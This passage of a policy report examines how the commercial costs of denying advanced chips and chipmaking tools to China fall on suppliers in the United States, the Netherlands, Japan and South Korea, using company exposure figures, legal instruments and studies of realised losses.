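# Sharing the commercial cost of denying chips and chipmaking tools to China among the supplying countries

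## What is chip denial, and which firms does it bind?

Chip denial means refusing a country advanced computer chips and the equipment and services needed to make them. The United States has practised it against China on a large scale since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own rules in 2023. South Korea, the largest supplier of memory chips, has no matching rules, so American rules apply to its firms instead. These supplying countries form a loose coalition, held together partly by agreement and partly by American pressure. The stated purpose is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which announced the American rules, links such chips to Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. Governments carry out the denial by forbidding companies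 to sell these products to China.

### Who makes what

A chip starts as a design, and American firms such as Nvidia lead in designing the processors that run artificial intelligence. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and inspect the result, then repeat the cycle. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 rounds of printing, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 paper for the American Enterprise Institute. Nanometre figures name generations of chip technology, and smaller means newer. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea run the leading fabs. China's largest chipmaker is SMIC.

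Printing, or lithography, is the step with the fewest suppliers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and each costs $150 million to $400 million. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength, 193 nanometres in the types that matter most here. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, print through a layer of water between lens and wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of immersion machines, and Japanese firms are the other main producers of lithography machines.

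Immersion DUV has become the main point of dispute because a fab can print the same layer two, three or four times to get finer features than one pass allows. The method is slow and spoils many wafers, but SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without an EUV machine, as the American Enterprise Institute paper recounts.

American toolmakers are strongest in the steps around printing. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are major suppliers of deposition, etching and inspection machines, and for some types of machine they have had no foreign competitor. But *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points to Dutch and Japanese alternatives in metrology, the measuring of wafers during production. Japan's largest toolmaker is Tokyo Electron. Japanese firms also dominate the market for machines that process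 the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and they excel in the very pure chemicals that fabs use. Four of the ten largest toolmakers by revenue were American, four Japanese and two Dutch, according to a 2022 brief by Andre Barbe and Will Hunt for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

South Korean firms have roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, a computer's working memory. Samsung and SK Hynix are also the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Both companies own large fabs in China, so the controls can restrict them as buyers of chipmaking tools as well as sellers of memory.

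### The legal instruments

The basic instrument is the export licence. A government publishes a list of goods, and exporters need a licence to ship anything on it. How strict the requirement is depends on how officials review applications. Under American rules, applications to supply advanced Chinese-owned fabs face a "presumption of denial", which is in effect a ban. Officials decide case by case on applications to supply multinationals' fabs in China.

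The United States has several other instruments that its allies mostly lack. The comparison below follows CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), a survey by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston.

| American instrument | What it does | Allied equivalent in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Requires a licence for listed goods | Yes. The Netherlands and Japan have added chipmaking tools on their own authority |
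| End-use rule | Requires a licence for unlisted goods too, if they are going to a fab that makes advanced chips | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Entity List | Requires a licence for sales to named organisations, such as Huawei | None in the Netherlands; narrower powers in Japan and South Korea |
| US-persons rule | Requires Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even with wholly foreign equipment | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
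| Foreign direct product rule | Extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or parts | No meaningful equivalent |

Under the end-use rule, a toolmaker can lose one sale of a machine and keep another, depending on which chips the buyer's plant makes. In October 2022 the United States set the thresholds at logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM of 18 nanometres and below, and flash memory of 128 layers or more. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants therefore faced a presumption of denial on all American tools, including general-purpose ones, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose tools.

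The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made on American machines as American. According to CSIS's survey, this covers effectively every chip in the world. The Department applied the new rule to South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory because it judged that Seoul had no equivalent controls, and it left open an exemption if Seoul adopted them.

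Allied law grew out of a different tradition and takes the Wassenaar Arrangement as its main reference. This forum of 42 states replaced the West's Cold War embargo committee and keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item requires consensus among the members, which include Russia, and can take up to three years. Under its founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

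Analysts differ on how much this constrains the Netherlands and Japan. On the stricter reading, Wassenaar let the Dutch government restrict EUV machines but not less advanced ones. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which Allen wrote with Emily Benson in early 2023, explains the technical definition. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which excludes immersion DUV machines because their light is exactly 193. A second test, based on the smallest feature a machine can print, also excludes them because the prescribed formula ignores repeated printing. ASML believed at the time that the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws.

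Under the looser reading, the Wassenaar list is a minimum. Members decide for themselves what to license, and other laws let them control more. Article 9 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Article 48 of Japan's 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows controls for the sake of international peace and security. The Netherlands and Japan used these existing powers in 2023, which is strong evidence for the looser reading. CSIS concludes in its survey that a lack of legal authority cannot by itself explain the allies' reluctance. The allies do remain more constrained in the other instruments. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors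 could not.

### From the EUV halt to the 2023 regulations

The first important denial concerned a $150 million EUV machine. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell it to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The rules at the time let them require a licence for a foreign product if American components made up more than 25 percent of its value, but an audit found that the machine fell below that threshold. They then pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes at least four rounds of talks, an appeal by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, and a classified intelligence report that Prime Minister Mark Rutte received at the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch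 government did not renew it and has not licensed an EUV machine for China since.

On 7 October 2022, after consulting its allies, the United States acted alone and issued rules covering advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. In late January 2023 it reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding" with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments published no text. CSIS's sources confirmed two elements: the allies would restrict advanced lithography machines, and they would stop their firms from selling China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy.

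Japan's regulations, published on 23 May 2023 and in force since 23 July, cover 23 types of equipment. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* counts eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023 and extended controls beyond EUV to immersion DUV. Neither set of rules names China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch step "country-neutral", and the Japanese controls also apply to all destinations. In practice, licensing can still differ between buyers. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s new chip equipment export rules take effect*, Japan offers a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including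 the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

Chinese chipmakers stocked up on equipment in the months between the American rules and the allied ones. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited in CSIS's survey. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

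The scope of the controls has kept changing. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more DUV machines in September 2024. At the start of December 2026, Congress was still considering the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls into line with American ones. Several European governments oppose the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

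### Why the United States moved first

One reason was that Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and a negotiation would have given them more time to do so. The other was that Washington wanted to show allies it would not ask them to bear a cost it was unwilling to bear itself. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the rules, discussed this three weeks after their release at a Center for a New American Security event, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said allies kept telling him that America should have "skin in the game", and he called the October rules a "down payment". The rules quickly affected American firms. Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million.

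Restricting the tools before reaching an agreement was a risk, though a fairly small one at first. Estevez said that only American firms made the 11 or so types of tool on the new list, so no foreign rival could immediately take their orders. He conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop such tools over time, but he expected to have an agreement before they did.

Backfilling happens when a supplier in one country takes the orders that another country's controls have forced its rival to give up. Suppose an American and a Japanese toolmaker build etching machines of similar quality, and a Chinese fab buys ten a year from the American firm at $5 million each. The US government then bans the sales. If Japan does nothing, the fab buys its ten machines a year from the Japanese firm instead. The American firm loses $50 million a year in sales to its rival, which can spend part of that money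 developing better machines to win customers in Taiwan and Korea. If Japan also bans the sales, the fab goes without the machines, and the Japanese firm gives up the extra sales as well as any sales of such machines it already had in China.

Where no foreign substitute exists, backfilling takes longer because someone must first develop the product. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of the American specialities because entry would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small share of the market. A Chinese market without American competitors might have made that investment worthwhile. CSIS's paper on the deal roughly estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the missing American equipment on its own, but might have needed as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

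### Shared benefit, concentrated cost

When a country denies chips to China, its allies share in the security this is meant to provide. An internal Dutch defence ministry memo concluded in October 2020 that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. If that is right, a Dutch refusal to sell benefits every NATO member, including the many that make no chipmaking tools and lose no orders.

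The lost sales, by contrast, fall on a small number of companies. The Dutch government expected its 2023 order to produce 24 one-off licence applications and then 20 a year, nearly all from a small group of manufacturers, according to Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed press reports that Japan's 2023 rules covered around ten Japanese suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric and Ulvac. The technical limits that officials set determine which firms lose the most sales. Limits on immersion DUV reduce ASML's sales, limits on deposition tools reduce those of Applied Materials and its Japanese competitors, and limits on high-bandwidth memory reduce those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Officials choose these limits for their effect on China, and Estevez said that his bureau does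 not balance trade against national security. A supplying country that stays out gets the same protection as the rest and can also take its rivals' orders. Each government in the coalition therefore has reason to want strict controls that fall on another country's firms.

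## Which countries' suppliers have most to lose?

American firms earn the most money in China, but the Netherlands has the most at stake relative to its economy. Japan's largest toolmaker depends on China for a bigger share of its sales than its American and Dutch rivals do. South Korea's potential loss is harder to express as a percentage because its two big memory makers both sell chips in China and own factories there.

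These figures all measure exposure, meaning the revenue a firm earns in China that controls could remove. The table uses the companies' accounts for financial years ending in 2025. Shares are of total revenue, including servicing. The figures for China are approximate, except for ASML's.

| Firm | Year ended | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Chinese revenue relative to home GDP |
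|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | December 2025 | €32.7bn | €9.5bn | 29% | 0.8% |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | March 2025 | ¥2.4tn | ¥1.0tn | just over 40% | 0.2% |
| Applied Materials (US) | October 2025 | $28.4bn | $8.5bn | 30% | 0.03% |
| Lam Research (US) | June 2025 | $18.4bn | $6.2bn | 34% | 0.02% |
| KLA (US) | June 2025 | $12.2bn | $4.0bn | 33% | 0.01% |
| Nvidia (US) | January 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn | 13% | 0.06% |

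The table shows sales that the controls still allowed at the time, and so what the firms had left to lose. Nvidia's fiscal year fell almost entirely in 2024, before the US government restricted the main AI chip Nvidia was selling to China.

The countries differ most clearly in the last column. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned about $19 billion in China, well above ASML's total, but that is only about 0.06 percent of American GDP. ASML's Chinese sales alone equal about 0.8 percent of Dutch GDP, 13 times the American share.

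A supplier's lost revenue overstates its country's loss, because part of that revenue would have paid for components made elsewhere. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer in California, so when ASML loses an order, American workers lose some business too. Even so, much of ASML's loss would fall on the Netherlands, where ASML (2025) reports holding about 65 percent of its long-term assets. The company makes under 2 percent of its sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, so it has no large home market to make up for lost sales in China.

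### What the ASML percentages count

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 27 to 33 percent, mostly because some count all sales and others only machine sales. ASML's sales totaled €32.7 billion, with €24.5 billion from machines and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. Sales to China were €9.5 billion, or 29 percent of the total, down from 36 percent in 2024.

China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41 percent to 33 percent in a year, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. Caixin Global (2026) calls the 33 percent a share of revenue and compares it with China's 36 percent share of total sales in 2024, which makes the decline look like three percentage points. The decline was eight points for machine sales and seven for total sales.

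The lowest figure is in CSIS's 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which puts China at 27 percent of ASML's revenue and the United States at roughly 16 percent. The American figure matches ASML's accounts for 2024, but the American share fell to 12.5 percent in 2025. The 27 percent doesn't match China's share in 2024, in 2025, or in 2023, when it was 26 percent. The best figure for total exposure in 2025 is therefore 29 percent.

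This percentage can fall without ASML losing any Chinese business. In January 2026 the company expected China's share to drop to about 20 percent of sales that year, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. At the time it forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion. By October it had raised the forecast to €44 billion to €45 billion, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). If Chinese sales stayed at €9.5 billion, they would make up 21 percent of the new total.

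ASML has also underestimated Chinese demand before. In July 2025 it predicted a Chinese share of around 25 percent for the year, Caixin Global reports. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, later wrote in ASML's *Financial performance* that the DUV business in China had been "stronger than anticipated".

### Barred sales, threatened sales and servicing

ASML's exposure has three parts, and controls affect each differently. One is EUV machines, which are already barred from sale to China. They brought in €11.6 billion worldwide in 2025 but nothing in China, so a stricter rule would not reduce ASML's Chinese revenue from them. The revenue ASML might have earned by selling them there falls under the question of actual losses.

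Immersion DUV machines make up the largest part of the sales still at risk. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took close to 90 of the 129 that ASML sold in 2024, or 70 percent, and that these purchases were worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

ASML's accounts allow a rough check for 2025. Plants in China bought about €8.1 billion worth of machines, a third of ASML's machine sales, and none of them were EUV. ASML's machines other than EUV and immersion DUV brought in only €2.6 billion worldwide. Even if China bought all of those, it must have spent the remaining €5.5 billion on immersion machines, which is more than half of the €10.3 billion that ASML earned from them. The true share was probably higher, since other countries buy the older machines too.

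Some of these buyers are foreign companies with fabs in China. ASML assigns each sale to the country where the customer's plant is, so a machine for a Samsung or SK Hynix fab in China counts as a Chinese sale. A rule aimed only at Chinese-owned fabs would therefore threaten only part of the revenue in the headline figures.

Subtracting the €8.1 billion of machines from China's €9.5 billion leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025. Because the published 33 percent is rounded, the figure could be anywhere from €1.3 billion to €1.6 billion. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+, gives the usually cited range as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which roughly agrees with this estimate.

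Servicing includes maintenance, spare parts and software updates. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site in China. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines may now be running in Chinese fabs. Servicing brings in less income than new machines, but ASML would be more certain to lose it under a ban, because it can offer an undelivered machine to a customer in Taiwan or Korea but cannot sell that customer the maintenance of a machine already in China.

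The MATCH Act, the bill before Congress, threatens both kinds of income. According to IO+, it would require ASML to stop deliveries to China and stop supporting the machines already there. Critics of the bill estimate that it puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. At the average exchange rate for 2025, ASML's machine sales to China were slightly more than $9 billion, and its total Chinese sales were nearly $11 billion. The estimate is therefore a plausible upper figure for one year's business, but it is not a forecast of lost profit.

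A narrower ban covering only immersion machines and all servicing would still affect most of this revenue. It would have put at least €7 billion of ASML's 2025 sales at risk, which is what remains of the €9.5 billion after subtracting every other type of machine that China could have bought.

Some of ASML's Chinese revenue only covers the cost of building the machines. The company's gross margin, the part of sales left after direct production costs, was 52.8 percent in 2025. If its Chinese business earned the same margin, it contributed about €5 billion, compared with the €4.7 billion ASML spent on research and development that year. Losing that sum permanently would matter to the company, though strong demand elsewhere could replace part of it.

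### American toolmakers and chip designers

The American toolmakers' remaining Chinese sales go mainly to plants making older chips and to foreign-owned fabs. China accounted for 29 percent of Applied Materials' revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, down from a peak of 45 percent in early fiscal 2024. That peak came more than a year after the first controls, so they had not stopped Chinese orders for permitted tools from growing.

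A tighter rule can threaten only part of these sales. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The change blocked $110 million of Applied Materials' shipments in one quarter, before Washington suspended it after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Parameter, a market news site, reports an estimate that the wider restrictions would cut Applied's fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million. That is about 7 percent of Applied's fiscal 2025 revenue in China and about 2 percent of its worldwide revenue.

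A new rule can also destroy the value of goods that chip designers have already made. Nvidia designed a slower AI processor, the H20, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 Washington told the company that it would need a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter.

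AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, took a charge of about $800 million over a similar processor, the MI308. Each company's charge came to around 3 percent of its previous year's revenue. AMD depended more on China overall, earning 24 percent of its 2024 revenue there, but that included sales of ordinary computer processors, which the AI chip rules did not cover.

These write-downs are firmer numbers than most estimates of exposure because they concern chips already built or ordered. They exclude future sales the companies might have made, and they can prove too high if a government later lets firms sell the chips. Washington later allowed Nvidia to keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, IO+ reports. Such an arrangement preserves some of a firm's Chinese revenue but takes part of the profit.

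Because Nvidia is so large, the dollar value of its Chinese sales is also a poor measure of how much it depends on them. Nvidia sold $17.1 billion in China, twice as much as Applied Materials, but this was only 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue. A toolmaker that gets a third of its sales from China would have to grow much more elsewhere to replace them.

### Japan's dependence is spread across more firms

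Tokyo Electron, Japan's clearest case, sells machines for coating, etching, deposition and cleaning, and earned just over 40 percent of its revenue from Chinese plants in the year to March 2025. That is a higher share than ASML's, but Japan's economy is more than three times the size of the Netherlands', so the same loss of sales would matter less nationally.

Screen, another Japanese firm, specialises in wafer-cleaning machines. Japan already restricts exports of some advanced models, but Screen can still sell less advanced ones to Chinese fabs, so a ban on all sales to a fab would cost it more than another ban on particular machines.

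Nikon and Canon both make lithography machines, but only Nikon competes with ASML in immersion DUV. CSIS names both Japanese firms, along with ASML, among the MATCH Act's primary targets. A ban limited to immersion machines would affect Nikon but not Canon's older types of machine. Canon also has large camera and printer businesses, so lithography matters less to the company as a whole.

Advantest sells equipment that tests finished chips. Japan's 2023 list covers tools for making and inspecting wafers, not this kind of tester, so Advantest faces less direct risk from the existing controls. Its sales can still fall if Chinese firms produce fewer advanced chips, but they can rise if chipmakers elsewhere expand to replace that output.

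Japan's exposure is spread across several firms, so its government can choose technical limits that affect some of them and spare others. The Dutch government has much less room to do this. ASM International, the second large Dutch toolmaker, makes deposition machines and has only about a tenth of ASML's revenue. Even if it earned a third of its revenue in China, its sales there would be around €1 billion. Dutch exposure therefore comes mostly from ASML, and mostly from one type of machine it makes.

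### South Korea can lose factories as well as sales

American rules restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but Samsung and SK Hynix can still sell ordinary memory for phones and computers there. Counting all of the two companies' Chinese revenue as exposed to AI chip controls would therefore greatly overstate the risk. Samsung's figures need particular care because the company also sells phones, televisions and other electronics.

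Samsung and SK Hynix are also exposed through their factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants provide a large part of each company's output. Both companies sell the chips around the world, so a ban on equipment for the plants could also reduce their sales outside China.

Memory makers regularly replace tools and upgrade their plants to fit more data on each wafer. A fab that cannot get new equipment or servicing sees its costs rise relative to competitors' and may eventually have to close. Samsung and SK Hynix cannot simply move their plants out of China. CSIS reports that both have received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. The waivers keep the factories running, but a company planning a five- or ten-year investment still does not know whether it can maintain it.

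Korean firms could also gain from some controls. China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment. An abrupt end to deliveries or servicing would reduce their production, and CSIS warns that this would push memory prices higher during a severe shortage. Prices had already risen about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix would get higher prices for chips made in Korea, paid by electronics companies and data-centre operators. The net effect on the two firms depends on whether their factories in China keep their access to tools.

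Smaller Korean toolmakers lack this protection. Jusung Engineering, which makes deposition machines, has earned most of its recent revenue in China, and the foreign direct product rule can apply to its products. A loss that Samsung could absorb might threaten a company of this size, even though it would barely show in South Korea's national accounts. Chips as a whole, by contrast, make up more than a fifth of the country's exports.

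### China's retaliation creates other losers

Suppliers can also suffer when China responds to the controls with its own restrictions. The firms this hurts are often not those whose exports the coalition has restricted.

In May 2023, after a cybersecurity review, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. This gave South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix a chance to take Micron's orders, so a measure against one coalition member could benefit firms in another. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced a major expansion of its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products ranging from specialised chips to ammunition. The timing links the ban closely to the chip controls, but American buyers of the metals bore the cost.

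The case of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, is less directly connected. The Dutch government intervened to take control of the company in autumn 2025, a decision CSIS attributes partly to American pressure related to the rule on companies owned by listed firms. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting chip shortage led to shutdowns at the Mexican plants of Honda, a Japanese carmaker with no part in the dispute among China, the Netherlands and the United States.

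At most part of this is a cost of denying advanced chips, because Nexperia makes older types and the dispute also concerned Dutch control over a Chinese-owned company. American export policy contributed to the dispute, but no available figure separates its effect from that of the other causes.

China's recent measures against Japan are even harder to attribute to chip controls. In June 2026 it placed 20 Japanese organisations on an export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security (Hsiao 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it imposed provisional measures that require importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas chipmakers use to form thin films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent. The affected producers include Shin-Etsu Chemical, a materials company rather than a toolmaker.

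China says it imposed the September measure because Japanese firms sold the gas at unfairly low prices. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, places it among various measures against Japan during a wider quarrel. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Japan might therefore have faced much of this pressure even if it had not restricted chipmaking tools. The deposits also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers, since Japan is the leading producer of the gas at the purity they need.

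ASML faces a more direct danger if the coalition tightens its rules. In April 2026 China adopted regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework. IO+ reports that foreign companies risk heavy penalties under Chinese decrees from the same year if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had to stop servicing machines in China, it could lose the service income and face a Chinese penalty for breaking the contract, but if it kept servicing them, it could face American penalties.

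## How much have suppliers actually lost?

So far, suppliers have lost much less than they stood to lose. The big toolmakers' sales in China rose for two years after the October 2022 rules. China's share of their business fell in 2025, but demand for AI chips has since pushed total sales to new highs at ASML and Applied Materials. They may still have earned less than they would have without the controls. A firm's realised loss is the profit it would have earned without the controls minus the profit it did earn, and the first figure is always an estimate.

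### From exposure to lost profit

Exposure overstates loss because controls usually bar only some of a firm's Chinese sales. The firm may find other buyers for some of the barred goods, and it saves the cost of making the rest. The calculation is therefore:

Realised loss = total revenue × China's share × part barred × part not replaced × profit margin

A hypothetical toolmaker has $10 billion of revenue, 40 percent of it from China. A new rule bars half of its sales there, and the firm replaces 60 percent of the barred sales elsewhere. Its margin is 45 percent.

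| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $10bn × 40% | $4bn |
| Barred sales | $4bn × 50% | $2bn |
| Barred sales not replaced | $2bn × 40% | $0.8bn |
| Lost profit | $0.8bn × 45% | $0.36bn |

The lost profit is 9 percent of the exposure. This result depends heavily on the replacement rate, which is the hardest number to find in a company's accounts. The firm would lose $0.9 billion if it replaced none of the barred sales and $0.09 billion if it replaced 90 percent of them.

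Which new orders count as replacements is also debatable. Suppose a Chinese fab cannot buy etching machines, so its customers have their chips made in Taiwan. The Taiwanese fab then needs more machines, and the toolmaker gets an order because of the export control. Most orders from the AI boom, however, would have come anyway. They reduce the loss only if the toolmaker is working at full capacity, because it can then use the machine it would have sent to China to serve another customer sooner. With spare capacity, it could have filled both orders.

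Toolmakers' executives have tended to say that barred orders move elsewhere. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China were shut out of growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a brief disruption. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and does not model China separately. Executives have good reason to reassure investors, so these remarks are weak evidence of how much business moved.

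### Stockpiling and the rise in Chinese sales

American toolmakers expected the 2022 rules to reduce their revenue quickly. According to The Diplomat (2023), Lam Research forecast a revenue drop of about $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA forecast a drop of nearly $900 million. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place* (2022) estimated the combined lost revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA at $1.4 billion to $5.0 billion, compared with their Chinese revenue of $15.6 billion. Rhodium's range for each company is about 9 to 32 percent of its Chinese sales, so it seems to have applied the same percentages to all three, although they sell different kinds of machine.

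Sales to China then rose. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives figures that the committee obtained from these three firms and from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The five companies' revenue from China reached $38 billion in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which Gregory Allen published in November 2024, covers a longer period. It compares six toolmakers' revenue growth in China with their growth in the rest of the world from 2016 to 2024, using the share of revenue they report from China and an estimate for 2024. The six are Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. The three American firms' combined revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year, though one of the three could still have had a bad year. ASML and the two Japanese firms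 also did better in China than elsewhere.

Allen's main explanation is that Chinese chipmakers bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably soon buy less. A Lam executive described "inventory stocking" the following month. Many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

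Stockpiling makes it very hard to tell when a loss occurred. A fab might plan to buy ten machines a year for three years but, fearing a ban, buy 20 in the first year, ten in the second and none in the third, when the ban takes effect. The toolmaker still sells 30 machines, but looking only at the first year would show a gain of ten over the plan, and comparing only the second and third years would show a loss of ten.

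The CSIS study disproves the claim that the controls had shrunk toolmakers' business in China by 2024. It cannot show that the controls cost toolmakers nothing, because it does not estimate what sales would have been without them. If Lam's sales in China would have doubled without the controls but instead rose by half, Lam lost revenue it would otherwise have earned. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, paid for the study, in which Allen argues that half-measures bring most of the costs of strict controls but few of the benefits.

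Allen also writes that toolmakers found buyers in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere for the advanced machines that China could no longer buy. The House committee's figures cast some doubt on whether this happened on a large scale before 2025, because they imply that the five firms' revenue outside China fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to $59 billion in 2024. Redirected sales may have softened that fall. But total revenue held up because sales to China grew, as fabs there bought machines that the rules still allowed.

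### Losses that company revenue hides

A company can maintain its sales even as production moves out of its home country. CSIS estimated the three American toolmakers' revenue from chipmaking machines sold in China, excluding servicing and unrelated equipment, and compared the total with American customs data on exports of such machines to China. In 2016 sales were 1.1 times exports, so nearly all the machines shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1.

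Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift of production abroad began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods exported from the United States. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in 2020 that he expected new rules to affect tools from the company's California plant, and that KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to major expansions in Singapore, and Lam's largest plant is in Malaysia. Payments based on company profits would not reach the American workers and parts makers who lost work when production moved.

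Losing customers permanently to Chinese toolmakers could eventually cost suppliers more than the barred sales. Chinese firms supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, up from 1.3 percent in 2020. Estimates of their share of the Chinese market in 2023 range from 9.6 percent in CSIS's data to 15 percent from the research firm Bernstein. The House committee's figure is 14 percent, up from 6 percent in 2020. Chinese toolmakers were still gaining market share worldwide in 2026, from a modest level, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026).

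Analysts disagree, even within CSIS, about how much of this growth the controls caused. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argues that broad American rules "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools, and that the orders went to Chinese and third-country suppliers. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American toolmaker, funded the report.

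Allen replies that China set its targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, before the modern controls, and that it came to dominate solar-cell equipment without American controls on those tools. He collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that growth slowed somewhat after 2021 but remained high. The data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be large.

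One of Allen's own examples supports the opposing view. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, the company put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls. Toolmakers therefore probably did lose some customers because of American policy, but this evidence doesn't show how many of those customers they would have lost to China's industrial policy anyway.

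### What the studies of harm measured

The strongest evidence of harm comes from economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who have no obvious commercial stake in the answer. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American companies that had Chinese customers on the US Entity List or two similar US lists with American firms that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The firms being compared were of similar size and in the same industry. This comparison provides the counterfactual that the CSIS study lacks.

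An event study compared suppliers' share prices after a customer was added to an export-control list with the prices that general market movements would predict. It covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than expected. That equals $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all of them.

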